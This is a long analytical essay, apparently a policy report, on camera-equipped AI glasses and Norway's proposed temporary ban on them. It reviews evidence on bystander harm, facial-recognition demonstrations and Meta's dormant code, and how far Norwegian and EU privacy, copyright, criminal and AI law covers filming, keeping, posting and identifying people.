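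The third premise is probably true of most casual encounters. Nearly all of the present evidence supports it, and the main evidence against it is Meta's account of its own tests. The premise is weaker as a claim about what a light could do, because a larger red light with an audible shutter might restore much of the signal that a raised phone gives, although people would still have to learn what it meant.

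Two other tools leave bystanders to protect themselves from other people's glasses. Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, wrote a free app called Nearby Glasses that alerts people when Meta's glasses are close by. Hong reports more than 100,000 downloads, though Jeanrenaud calls the app imperfect. Its alerts give little indication of whether the glasses are recording, and in a busy shopping centre they might go off all day. An experimental system called BystandARIA gives bystanders a small light that signals to the glasses whether to blur their faces. In controlled tests it read the signals with 85% accuracy, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, but it was sensitive to lighting, distance and movement.

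### What people object to, and what they would do

Wang and colleagues also described six situations to their participants: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Bystanders were most concerned about filming among strangers in the gym, at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and in the hospital, at 5.26. Wearers found filming most reasonable on a street with travel companions, at 5.92. They rated it lowest in the gym and the hospital, though the gym average of 4.17 was still just above neutral.

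Overall, wearers and bystanders disagreed significantly about two protections. Bystanders wanted more control over whether wearers share the footage, and more of them expected wearers to ask for consent first. In the gym, the gap on control over sharing was about one point on the scale. People seem to object to what may happen to the recording as well as to the camera itself, which fits Basu's view. Bystanders who knew the glasses well were about as concerned as those who did not, while wearers grew less concerned with experience. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show how attitudes will change as the glasses spread, but it gives little support to the idea that bystanders will get used to them.

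The argument concludes that bystanders cannot object or move away, which assumes that they would if they knew. Most participants said they would act. Depending on the situation, 52% to 80% would avoid the camera, with the highest share in the shopping mall. Between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and no more than 13% would complain to anyone in authority. In most situations only 10% to 15% would passively accept the filming, but at work 35% would, perhaps because it is awkward to object to a colleague or a boss.

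People tend to be less willing to confront someone in person than they say in a questionnaire. Chen took 200 photos and videos without receiving a complaint. If a quarter of the people he filmed had noticed and been willing to speak up, he would have received many. Either hardly anyone noticed or people object much less often than they say they will, and his trial can't show which. Turning away from a camera takes little courage, though, and the strongest argument for a visible signal may be that it lets people do so without confronting anyone.

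Some of the people the Norwegian ban is meant to protect would need more than the knowledge that they are being recorded. A patient in a hospital bed or a cashier at the till cannot easily leave, and a three-year-old will not object to a phone any more than to a pair of glasses. In a kindergarten, the staff need to see the camera, and they can already tell a parent to put a phone away. They cannot do the same with glasses if they don't notice the camera. That is a good reason to treat glasses differently from phones there, but it has little to do with the children's own ability to consent.

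### The Sydney study of Instagram videos

The most widely cited evidence of harm is a preprint released in August 2026 by Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston at the University of Sydney. They analysed 350 public Instagram videos, posted between September 2023 and March 2026, in which people approached women uninvited in public or semi-public places. Many of the videos come from pick-up artists, men who film and post their attempts to get a woman's phone number or Instagram name. Some of the women were at work, at the gym or on the beach in swimwear, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026).

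Press reports have been imprecise about the two main numbers. For the first, Hong reports that about 60% of the videos in the whole sample showed potentially harassing behaviour. According to the university's account, the researchers classified around 60% of the interactions as potential harassment in a subset of covertly filmed point-of-view videos. The account doesn't give the size of the subset, so nobody can convert the figure into a number of videos. The researchers were classifying how the men behaved, so the figure also isn't the share of videos that were secretly filmed.

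The second number, around 43%, does refer to the videos analysed, or about 150 of them. The women in these videos were exposed to abusive comments online, some of which revealed personal details. The abuse came from viewers after publication rather than from the man with the glasses, but he had usually made it possible by leaving comments open. Comments were open on 93.3% of the posts, according to the preprint, as quoted by 404 Media.

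The study cannot show how common this behaviour is among people who wear AI glasses. The researchers found the videos by searching for hashtags and keywords that pick-up artists use, so they would have found pick-up artists even if 99 out of 100 wearers only ever filmed their own holidays. Half of all wearers could also be filming strangers secretly without posting the footage, and the search would not find those videos. To estimate how common it is, researchers would need a random sample of wearers or bystanders.

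Even the number of real incidents is uncertain, because the researchers included videos that seemed staged or comic. This was reasonable, because they were studying a genre that may make harassment look normal, and it is often impossible to tell a performance from the real thing. But a staged video has no unknowing victim, so the 350 videos can't all be counted as cases of secret recording.

The researchers also report a clear correlation between more covert filming and more severe harassment. A hidden camera could embolden men, who would behave better if the woman could see it. Equally, the men who intend to go furthest could be taking the most care to hide the camera. A collection of finished videos cannot show which explanation is right. A ban on glasses would reduce harassment under the first explanation, but under the second, men might mainly switch to other equipment.

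The study establishes that these videos are an organised genre with a recognisable method, and that the women in them are often harmed first by the man and then by his audience. Many of the women were visibly uneasy or trying to get away. Knowing about the camera would not have prevented the approach, but it would have given them a reason to leave sooner and not share their Instagram names. Stilinovic points out that a woman can block someone who has her phone number, whereas an Instagram name allows anyone who sees the video to look for her.

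Instagram could remove much of this material without any law on glasses. Its head, Adam Mosseri, promised to take down videos that harass people in this way, and the company disabled several accounts with millions of followers. Almost a month after the promise, 404 Media's reporter still easily found pages of similar videos. The Sydney researchers think the clips are hard to moderate because they look like ordinary conversations and contain no nudity or explicit threats. That is a reason to act before the clips are published, though not necessarily to act only at beaches and gyms. The researchers also found women who had been filmed on the street and in the stairwells of their own buildings, neither of which is among the examples Norway's government has given.

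### From a face to a name

Software can identify a woman in a video much faster than commenters, who need time and luck. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this with I-XRAY, which combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with face search engines, a large language model and public databases, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab. The glasses took a picture of a stranger's face, and the search engine PimEyes looked for the same face on the web. From the results and the databases, the system could produce a name, a phone number and a home address.

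The students tried the system on people around the campus and on the streets of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* describes a video in which Ardayfio explains that the details appeared on the wearer's phone after a few seconds. In two cases the students used these details to chat with strangers as if they had met before, and the strangers did not know they were part of an experiment. The students never released the system. Instead they published advice on how people can remove themselves from the databases it relied on.

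I-XRAY was a demonstration with no published error rate, and it worked only on people whose faces and details were already online. The glasses did not need facial recognition. They took a close, frontal picture without the stranger noticing, but a phone photo of the same quality would have given the same result. A Norwegian rule against facial recognition features in glasses, such as the one Tung suggested in August, would therefore not cover anyone who sends the picture to a separate service. To cover that case, the law would have to forbid identifying strangers with any device or website.

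Meta has since worked on its own version. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that the company planned a feature called Name Tag, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them from the AI assistant. Meta was considering launching it as early as this year. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* cites an internal document describing a plan to release it first at a conference for blind people. Face recognition could help people who cannot see who has entered a room, so Meta had chosen its most sympathetic users for the launch. According to the document, Meta also expected a "dynamic political environment" in the United States to keep privacy advocates busy with other issues.

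In April Meta said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before introducing any facial recognition. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed in June that core parts of the system had already been in the Meta AI app since January. Many functions of the glasses require the app, which people have downloaded more than 50 million times.

Meta had never switched the facial recognition feature on for the public. According to WIRED's analysis of the code, the software would turn each face the glasses captured into a faceprint, a set of measurements that works like a fingerprint, and compare it with the faceprints stored on the wearer's phone. If it found a match, it would alert the wearer. If not, it would crop the face, index it and store it on the phone for later processing. According to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition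 feature*, a security researcher who reviewed the code found that no part of it was running or sending biometric data to Meta. Earlier versions of the app had a menu that invited users to "remember the people you met".

This design is more modest than I-XRAY, because a wearer could recognise someone only if that person's faceprint was already on the phone. It would not have given passers-by a stranger's home address. The storage of unrecognised faces is still troubling for bystanders, though. Someone who had never spoken to the wearer could have ended up in a biometric index on his phone without knowing it. Even if she saw the camera, she could not have objected to being indexed unless she knew what the software did with the picture.

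The day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the code. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company denied the timing was related. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory, a reply also carried in Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta had already distributed the code to millions of phones, which is fairly advanced for exploration but is not a decision to launch. It is unclear whether Meta still intends to release the feature. The episode matters for the Norwegian bill mostly because a software update could add identification to glasses that people already own, so a law that only described what the glasses could do when it passed might soon be out of date.

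### The contractors who watch the footage

A bystander may also lose control of a recording that the wearer never posts. In 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that subcontracted workers in Nairobi, Kenya, were reviewing and labelling footage from AI glasses, a routine step in training AI models. The footage was not anonymised, and the workers saw bank cards and people undressing or going to the bathroom. This account comes from Lucyd, which sells glasses without cameras and so has an interest in the story. Hong also reports that Meta subcontractors viewed intimate moments and that Meta is facing a lawsuit over it.

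Lucyd attributes the intimate footage to users who do not realise that the camera stays active after they put the glasses down on a nightstand or a bathroom counter. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's description, in which the wearer starts each recording or asks the assistant about something in view. Wearers may have started some of the recordings by accident or forgotten to stop them, but a person filmed undressed is equally exposed whatever the cause.

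Meta generally answers such concerns by saying that recordings stay private unless the user shares them, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). But "sharing" can include asking the assistant a question. Fortune points out that the wearer may have agreed to let the company review material shared with Meta AI or use it to improve its products, while the people recorded may not have agreed to either. The digital rights group EFF also warns prospective buyers that they are probably not the only ones who can see and hear their footage.

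The contractors who review footage are a small audience and presumably work under confidentiality rules, so their review is not publication in the ordinary sense. A reviewer in Nairobi is also unlikely to know who the people in the footage are, unless a bank card or a letter shows their names. But a bystander has even less chance to object to this review than to a video on Instagram, where a friend might recognise her and send her the video. The recording light may not alert her either, because newer glasses can leave it off when the camera only supplies a picture to the AI assistant.

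The proposed ban would prevent some of this material from being recorded, most obviously in gym changing rooms. It would do little about the scenes that the workers in Nairobi described if most of them took place in bedrooms and bathrooms, because the government has promised not to restrict private use. Guests and partners at home can also be recorded without knowing it.

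## What Norwegian law already forbids

Norwegian law already forbids some of what a person might do with AI glasses, but no single statute deals with cameras in public. The rules come from the Penal Code, the Copyright Act, data protection law and human rights law, and most of them apply to only one stage of that use.

Suppose a man wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses on a public beach near Oslo films a woman in a bikini while she talks to a friend on the next towel. Neither woman notices. He keeps the clip on his phone, posts it on Instagram, and then runs a still of the first woman's face through a recognition service to find out who she is. Both women live in Norway, and neither has agreed to any of this.

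### Filming her on the beach

Norway has no general offence of filming an adult in a public place without permission. Most of the rules that protect the person filmed apply only once the person filming does something with the clip. Oslo tingrett's *Fotomodell-saken* (2013), a dispute over a fashion magazine cover, records the argument that people cannot object to being photographed but can stop publication by refusing consent. That appears to be one side's argument rather than the court's finding. It is a little too simple, but it describes the structure of the law fairly well.

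The way he films can still be criminal. Section 266 of the Penal Code, in the English translation of the Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *The Penal Code* (2005), sets a fine or up to two years in prison for violating another person's peace by frightening, bothersome or otherwise harassing conduct. A man who circles the woman's towel with a phone and carries on after she tells him to stop could well be guilty. It is harder to argue that the wearer in the example violated her peace, because she noticed nothing. Section 266 fits open pestering better than discreet filming, though a court might take a stricter view if she found out later, particularly if he had filmed her in a changing room.

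Section 298 covers sexually offensive conduct in a public place or towards someone who has not consented. It might apply to filming up a skirt or zooming in on intimate body parts, but probably not to filming an ordinary view of a sunbather, however unpleasant the motive.

The operator of a swimming pool can also rely on section 268, which makes it an offence to stay on someone else's property without permission after being told to leave. An operator whose rules ban the glasses can tell a wearer to leave and call the police if he refuses. On an open beach, there is usually nobody who can do that.

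### The right to privacy

Section 102 of the Constitution gives everyone a right to respect for their private life and communications, as does Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights in similar terms. Both mainly bind the state. The most specific rule in section 102 limits when public authorities may search private homes, and *Grunnloven § 102* (2016), a report by Norway's human rights institution (NIM), deals with secret searches and surveillance by the police and the security service. Neither text makes the man on the beach a criminal, because section 14 of the Penal Code allows criminal sanctions only where a law authorises them, and a general right to privacy does not define an offence.

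However, the state must also protect people from each other. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a laundry basket to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter undressing. Swedish courts acquitted him of sexual molestation, and no other Swedish offence covered the filming. The European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had violated the girl's right to privacy by not protecting her adequately. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), a photographer had taken pictures of a newborn baby in a clinic without the parents' consent. Although nobody had published the pictures, the Court found a violation because Greek courts had not protected the baby.

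These judgments show that taking a picture can violate someone's privacy even if nobody publishes it. They do not show that Norway must ban filming on beaches, because both victims were children in places where no stranger should have been taking pictures, and states have considerable freedom in how they protect privacy. The judgments give Norway a strong reason to make sure the law covers secret filming in changing rooms and kindergartens, and a much weaker reason to pass laws about filming in shopping centres.

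### Recording the conversation

The glasses also record sound, which the law treats more strictly. Section 205 of the Penal Code makes it an offence to use technical means to secretly monitor or record "communication between other persons" without a right to do so. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, twice the maximum for publishing the clip under the rules discussed below. The wearer commits the offence by making the recording, even if he never plays it to anyone.

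The two women are talking to each other, and he is not part of the conversation. If he deliberately recorded it, section 205 probably covers him. The wording does not require a private place. He might argue that they were talking loudly enough for many people on the beach to hear, or that the recording was not secret because the recording light was on. A court would have to decide whether a white light that few people notice makes a recording open, and there appears to be no Norwegian ruling on glasses.

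He must also have acted intentionally, because the Penal Code punishes negligence only where a provision covers it, and section 205 does not. A person also acts intentionally if he thinks he may be committing the offence and chooses to go ahead even if he is. A father who films his daughter in the waves and accidentally records the neighbours' conversation has probably not committed a crime, but a man who moves closer in order to hear it has. The case is less clear for someone who knows that his glasses always record sound and doesn't care whose voices they pick up.

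The most important limit on section 205 is the phrase "other persons", which means that people can secretly record conversations they take part in without breaking it. The section therefore doesn't cover most of the pick-up videos that the University of Sydney researchers collected, since the man wearing the glasses was talking to the woman himself. It also doesn't cover many recordings made at work. *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, relays an account of employees who use smart glasses to record internal meetings and then post the recordings or use them as leverage. In Norway, an employee who records a meeting he is attending may break a duty of confidentiality or his employer's rules, but not section 205.

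Section 205 covers monitoring a conversation as well as recording it, so a wearer whose glasses transcribed the women's conversation live could commit the offence even without saving the sound. Filming with the microphone off would not breach section 205, because no conversation would be recorded.

### Keeping the clip

A clip in which the woman is recognisable is personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the collection, storage and sharing of such data, and it applies in Norway through the Personal Data Act, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*. A company that filmed her would need a legal basis, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that outweighed hers. It would also have to tell her about the recording and, in many cases, delete it if she asked.

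The man is a private individual, so the GDPR's household exemption may cover him. Portfolio's *Kapittel 6 Menneskerettigheter*, a chapter from a Norwegian law textbook, explains that the Personal Data Act does not apply to what a person does in purely personal or family activities, and gives a private address book as an example. If the exemption covers the clip, she has no right under the GDPR to have him delete it or to know that he has it.

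Data protection authorities in neighbouring countries have taken roughly this view. Poland's authority, UODO, wrote in *Inteligentne okulary* (2026) that the GDPR does not apply to wearers who record people for their own use, but does apply once they use the data for anything beyond purely personal or household purposes. In *Smart glasses*, Sweden's authority, IMY, applies the same rules to filming with the glasses as to filming with a mobile phone. IAPP reported that Norway's Data Protection Authority has also published guidance on the glasses.

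A ruling from the EU's Court of Justice complicates this view. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on it. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the footage helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the camera. In 2014 the Court held that surveillance which covers a public space, even partly, is directed outwards from the private sphere and cannot be a purely personal or household activity. Data protection rules therefore applied to Ryneš, though the Court noted that the law could take into account his interest in protecting his home.

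The judgment interpreted the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the exemption in essentially the same wording, and Norwegian authorities normally follow the Court's interpretation. Read literally, the judgment would exclude almost every holiday video from the exemption, because places like beaches are public. No authority seems to apply it that way to phones. The more natural reading is that it mattered that Ryneš's camera ran constantly and stored footage of everyone who passed. On that reading, a twenty-second clip is probably still exempt. Although they would move around, glasses that filmed everything their wearer saw all day would be much closer to Ryneš's fixed camera.

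The purpose of filming also matters. A pick-up artist who films in order to publish is not engaged in a purely personal activity, so the GDPR arguably covers him from the moment he starts filming. But until he posts the clip, only he knows what he intends to do with it.

Meta cannot rely on the wearer's exemption. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that give private people the means to process personal data. If the man asks the assistant about the woman and the glasses send her picture to Meta's servers, Meta needs its own legal basis for what it does with the picture. Ireland's data protection authority normally takes the lead in such cases because Meta's European headquarters are there. The Irish and Italian authorities both questioned Meta about the Ray-Ban Stories in 2021, according to IAPP. Norway can act alone in urgent cases, as it did in 2023,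 when its Data Protection Authority fined Meta a million kroner a day over its use of personal data for advertising.

### Posting it

Once the man posts the clip on an open Instagram account, he loses the household exemption. The Court of Justice settled this in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish who had made web pages about 18 of her colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies in a mildly humorous tone, gave some phone numbers and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot. The Court still held that publishing the information on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could read it, was clearly not part of private or family life.

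The law is less clear on closed accounts. Sharing the clip with four friends probably remains personal, and the GDPR's preamble lists social networking among the activities that can be exempt. Sharing it with 900 approved followers is hard to call a household activity, but *Lindqvist* does not give a threshold.

Section 104 of the Copyright Act, as passed by Stortinget in 2018, also forbids reproducing or publicly showing a photograph of a person without that person's consent. The wording mentions only photographs, but Norwegian lawyers generally read it as covering video too. The protection lasts for the person's lifetime and 15 years after the year of death.

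The exceptions matter more than the main rule for anyone filming on a beach. No consent is necessary if:

- the picture is of current and general interest
- the person is less important than the main content of the picture
- the picture shows a gathering, an outdoor procession or events of general interest

Two further exceptions cover photographers' own advertising and certain uses that the act permits elsewhere. None of the exceptions applies to the man's clip, because the woman is its subject and a stranger in a bikini is not newsworthy. He could have posted the clip freely if he had filmed the sunset and she had been a small figure at the edge of the frame. He might also have been able to post it if she had been a government minister in an argument with a lifeguard.

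Police issued a fine under this provision's predecessor in a case involving Rita Karlsen and the organisation Human Rights Service. Norsk Redaktørforening, the association of Norwegian editors, published an argument against the fine on the grounds that people who appear as part of a street scene suffer no violation of their privacy, at least if the photographer has not focused on them. That is a reasonable position for a crowd on Oslo's main street, but it does not support the man who focused his camera on one woman.

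According to the textbook from Portfolio, the Personal Data Act gives way to other statutes where they differ, so section 104, the special rule on pictures, allows somewhat more publication than the GDPR would alone. Under section 114, that rule protects only people who live or have lived in Norway. A German tourist who has never lived there could not use it, though she could still rely on the GDPR.

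A person who breaks section 104 can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. The woman can also claim whichever of these is best for her: a reasonable fee plus damages, damages alone, or the profit he made from the clip. If he acted intentionally or with gross negligence, the court also considers non-economic harm, and she can instead demand double the reasonable fee. That fee may be small if the clip earned him nothing. She would normally have to sue in Oslo District Court, even if she lived in Tromsø, because the act requires all civil cases of this kind to be brought there.

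Section 267 of the Penal Code applies if the post "violates the privacy of another person", and the maximum sentence is again one year. The threshold is higher than under section 104. In a November 2019 judgment, available in the legal database Lovdata, the Supreme Court required "a certain degree of sensitivity". The defendant had used Facebook to publish videos of a girl in vulnerable situations, pictures of her crying and a letter from the child welfare service. The Court had no doubt that this material was private. The livestreamed nappy change that Bentzen described would almost certainly meet the threshold, but a clip of a woman chatting on a beach may not.

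Since 2021, section 267 a of the Penal Code has also made it a separate offence to share offensive or obviously private pictures, film or sound without a right to do so, even with only one other person. Lawmakers aimed it largely at intimate images, so it would help someone filmed in a changing room more than the woman on the beach.

None of these rules directly requires Instagram to look for such videos. A Norwegian law on digital services will give platforms more responsibility, but it will not come until next year, Teknisk Ukeblad reported in July.

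### Searching for her name

The law is least clear about the last step. Under the GDPR, biometric data used to identify a person belongs to a specially protected category, along with health information and political opinions. The GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and for a commercial face search the only realistic exception is usually the person's explicit consent. The woman has not consented, so a service that turns her face into a searchable template is probably breaking the law.

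Enforcing that law against the service can be difficult. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database of faces gathered from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and that the decision was unenforceable. Norway's authority would get the same answer from a service based outside Europe.

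Whether the man himself breaks the GDPR also depends on the household exemption. He could say that he was merely curious and told nobody her name. But he gave a stranger's picture to a company that may keep it, which is hard to describe as a purely personal activity. The Court of Justice read the exemption narrowly in both *Lindqvist* and *Ryneš*, so he might well lose, although neither case involved a search like this. His defence would be better if the recognition software ran on his own phone and compared her with pictures he already had, as Meta's unreleased feature was apparently meant to do.

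The Penal Code does not make it an offence to find out a stranger's name, but it may apply to what the user does next. A user who repeatedly contacts, follows or watches the person in a way that is likely to frighten them could face up to four years in prison for serious stalking under section 266 a, but by then the user already knows where the person lives.

### Why the EU's ban on remote biometric identification does not cover him

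The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, includes a ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The technology identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The ban would not apply to the man even in an EU country, although what he did seems to fit this description.

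The ban covers only use "for the purposes of law enforcement", so it doesn't apply to a private person wearing AI glasses. Its drafters were worried about police connecting street cameras to a database and scanning everyone who walks past. Police may still do this in narrow cases, such as searching for a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, with safeguards including prior authorisation.

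He also searched for her that evening, whereas the ban covers only identification without significant delay. Even if the ban covered other users, the act's duties for users of AI systems do not apply to private individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Like the GDPR's household exemption, this leaves most wearers outside the law's scope.

The AI Act forbids AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and this ban is not limited to the police. It therefore applies more clearly to services that rely on such databases than to the people who use those services. Other remote identification systems can count as high-risk, which brings requirements for documentation and human oversight, though the EU has postponed these.

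None of this applies in Norway yet. The EU's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, but Norway needs its own statute to bring the act into national law. The government sent a draft out for consultation in June 2025, and CMS expected the law to take effect in mid-2026 or late summer. In August, when most of the rules were about to be in place in the EU, the Norwegian law was still not ready, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). On 9 October, Funderud's *Nye KI-regler* (2026) still described the ban on using AI to read employees' emotions as coming to Norway soon.

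The EU has meanwhile amended the AI Act. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reported that Norway's government opened a consultation on those changes on 30 October, but the consultation itself changes no Norwegian rules. The AI Act could therefore still be missing from Norwegian law when the Storting receives the bill on AI glasses next spring.

### The request for a stricter Norwegian ban

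In 2025, before the debate about AI glasses began, the ministry consulted on the law that would implement the AI Act. Norway's Data Protection Authority and Consumer Council both asked for a national ban on remote biometric identification that went further than the EU's.

The Data Protection Authority wanted the ban on remote biometric identification to apply whatever the purpose. Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification* reported that the authority called the technology a serious intrusion on the right to privacy in the Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, and said it could affect freedom of expression and assembly. The ministry assumed that such use was already illegal. The authority replied that borderline cases could arise and that an explicit prohibition should settle them.

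Forbrukerrådet, the Consumer Council, was most concerned that companies could use face recognition to add to the detailed profiles they already hold on consumers and to target advertising. It also mentioned false matches, discrimination and the loss of anonymity in public places, and pointed out that Norway's Privacy Commission had recommended a ban too.

The legal argument that Norway may do this rests on one sentence in Article 5(5) of the AI Act, which lets countries adopt more restrictive laws on remote biometric identification. Forbrukerrådet saw nothing in it that limits stricter national rules to the police and justice system, and the sentence contains no such limit. But the rest of Article 5(5) is about when countries may authorise police use, so an opponent could argue that the sentence only allows stricter rules on police use.

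The Council's reading is plausible, and Norway has other arguments if that reading is rejected. The GDPR lets countries add conditions and limits on the processing of biometric data. Both EU laws also largely exempt wearers who act purely privately, so Norway is arguably free to regulate them. On this basis, a ban on identifying strangers would be easier to defend than a ban on selling products that can do so, because a sales ban would also have to satisfy EEA trade rules.

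If the ban were added as a paragraph in the Norwegian AI law, it could inherit the act's exemption for personal use and fail to cover the man on the beach. It would have to state that it includes private individuals, then make exceptions for harmless cases such as a phone that sorts family photos by face. Micaelsen's predecessor showed some support for the request in August 2026, when she mentioned facial recognition in public as something to prohibit. Finn Myrstad of the Consumer Council told NTB he was glad that the government would look at it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

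### Is existing law enough?

In the summer of 2026, ministers answered calls for a ban by pointing to existing law, first in Tung's written answer to the Storting and later in an opinion piece by three ministers. Line Coll of the Data Protection Authority disagreed on 12 August, according to MLex's *Smart glasses need specific regulation, Norwegian privacy regulator says* (2026). She said legislators had written the current laws with other challenges in mind, and the glasses needed specific regulation on top of European privacy and AI rules. She also thought the companies behind the glasses collected too much personal data.

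In July she had already called that answer correct but passive. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, she complained that Norway limits the harmful effects of many other things but had not discussed doing so for the glasses. She also objected that shops were selling them before the rules meant to govern facial recognition, among other things, had come into force.

Both sides are partly right about how the rules apply. Norwegian law does apply to AI glasses, in that wearing a camera on one's face gives nobody a special right to film. But it applies to them much as it applies to phones, which people may use to film strangers. That was workable because anyone who objected could usually see the phone. If glasses remove that informal protection, the same rules will protect people less than they did before.

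In the beach example, Norwegian law largely does not cover the filming. It also largely does not cover keeping the clip, as long as the man does not share it and no court extends *Ryneš* to short recordings. It only partly covers the search for the woman's name. The service probably breaks the GDPR, but the man may not be breaking it, and the AI Act would not change that if it came into force in Norway.

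The strictest rule covers recording the friends' conversation, but it is probably also the hardest to enforce. The women do not know he recorded them, so they will not report it, and many similar cases would go unreported for the same reason. Even if they suspected something, the police would have to seize his phone for evidence and prove that he meant to record them.

The ministers' answer is strongest on posting the clip, because Section 104 plainly forbids it, the evidence is public, and the woman has a claim for compensation. But she has to find out about the video, identify an account that may be anonymous, and persuade the police or a court to take up the case. All of that takes longer than it takes a video to spread. If the man lives abroad, she may not succeed at all.

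Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people have reported to the Norwegian police that someone was filming with AI glasses, or what happened to those reports. The ministry could ask the police for them before it finishes the bill. Many dropped cases would suggest that the existing offences need better enforcement or a simpler procedure for victims. If the police mostly told people that no offence had taken place, that would be much better evidence for Coll's view that the law itself has to change.

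## Where the ban would apply and who would be exempt

Most of the existing rules depend on what someone does with a recording. The temporary ban would depend on where the wearer is, so a person could break it without filming anyone. The government has given three grounds for choosing the places. Combining the examples that Digi.no and ABC News published on 5 October gives this list:

- where the public goes: parks, bathing beaches, museums, shopping centres, amusement parks, public concerts and sporting events
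- where children are: schools, kindergartens, playgrounds, youth clubs, and other places and events for children
- where privacy is particularly important: healthcare facilities, and fitness centres with changing rooms and showers

Micaelsen offered these as places the ban could cover, and the bill may well differ. The list doesn't name swimming pools, public toilets or women's shelters. Leaving out swimming pools would be odd, since indoor pools have changing rooms and showers. The government will also consider adding universities, university colleges and other educational institutions.

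### Why a park but not a street

A ban in schools or clinics is fairly easy to defend. Schools are responsible for children while their parents are away. In a clinic or a shower, a single picture can do lasting harm to someone who had no choice about being ill or undressed there. These places also tend to have staff and a door or fence, which would make a ban easier to enforce.

Some of the proposed categories still have unclear boundaries. A ban in "fitness centres with changing rooms" could mean the whole building or just the changing rooms. The narrower version would leave people on the treadmills unprotected, and wearers would have to take their glasses off for part of each visit. Events for children are even harder to define. On 17 May, Norway's national day, schoolchildren march through the middle of nearly every town while their families film them. The parade is plainly an event for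 children, but it takes place in the street in front of a large part of the population.

The case for including parks, museums and shopping centres rests on the number of people there, since they are not especially vulnerable or exposed. The ministry's phrase, "der allmennheten ferdes" (roughly "where the public moves about"), describes a street better than a museum, but the government's examples include no streets, squares, buses or railway stations. According to ABC Nyheter, SV's demand in July concerned glasses that can film people on the street as well as on the beach.

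Micaelsen's explanation does not separate shopping centres and concerts from residential streets. In remarks reported by The Guardian and quoted in Slashdot's *Norway Plans Temporary Ban on Smart Glasses* (2026), he said he did not want people to worry about secret recording in places where they are "accustomed to not being monitored". But people are much more used to being monitored in a shopping centre, which has security cameras, or at a concert, where the audience films with phones, than on a quiet residential street. People don't expect a stranger to film them from a metre away, whereas a shop's camera belongs to a known company that has to tell people about it, but a stranger's filming is just as unexpected on the street as in a shop.

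He also warned of a society that "can be experienced as unsafe and cause us to withdraw", as quoted in TechSpot's *Norway wants to temporarily ban smart glasses in parks, beaches, and schools* (2026). This argument fits parks and beaches better. People go there by choice, stay for hours and wear less than usual, so someone who dreads being filmed may stop going, though she still has to use the street to get to work. That may explain why the government worries about people withdrawing from parks, but it hardly shows that they need less protection on the street.

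The good reasons for leaving out streets are practical. If the ban covered them, hardly anyone could wear the glasses outside their own home, which would come close to the total ban the government has ruled out. Such a ban would also apply at demonstrations, arrests and traffic accidents, which people sometimes have good reason to film. These are sensible reasons to accept a gap in the protection, but the harm to a bystander is no smaller on a pavement than in a place the ban covers.

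A ban that covers parks but not streets also needs clear boundaries. In Oslo, the park Studenterlunden runs alongside Karl Johans gate, the city's main street. A tourist wearing AI glasses could walk along the street legally but break the law by sitting on a bench in the park. Beaches are also hard to define, because Norway has around 100,000 kilometres of coastline, including islands, and people swim from bare rocks as well as sand. The law could let municipalities choose which parks and beaches to cover and put up signs, much as they already decide where dogs must be on a lead. Wearers would then know where the ban applied, but this approach would be slower and less uniform.

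The ministry could also give a separate reason for including beaches. People there are half undressed and many are children, so a beach is more like a changing room than a shopping centre. Playgrounds are already on the list as places for children. The argument for banning the glasses wherever the public goes would then be needed mainly for parks, shops, museums and events, where it is weakest.

### What would stay legal

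The government has promised that AI glasses will stay legal for private use and wherever nobody else risks being filmed without consent. If private use means use in private settings, the law must say which places count besides the wearer's home. A better test than ownership is whether people from outside the household or an invited group can normally enter. An ownership test would treat most shopping centres and gyms as private because companies own them, and could do the same for a playground that a housing cooperative owns between its blocks. Under the access test, a wedding in a hired hall would be private, and the couple could decide whether guests may wear AI glasses.

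The promised exemption for use without risk is harder to interpret. Reuters described it as applying to uses, but TechSpot wrote that the ban would not cover places without a risk to privacy. If the exemption depends on the place and the Storting classes beaches as risky, someone wearing the glasses alone on a beach would break the law. The same person could film until somebody else came along if the exemption depends on use.

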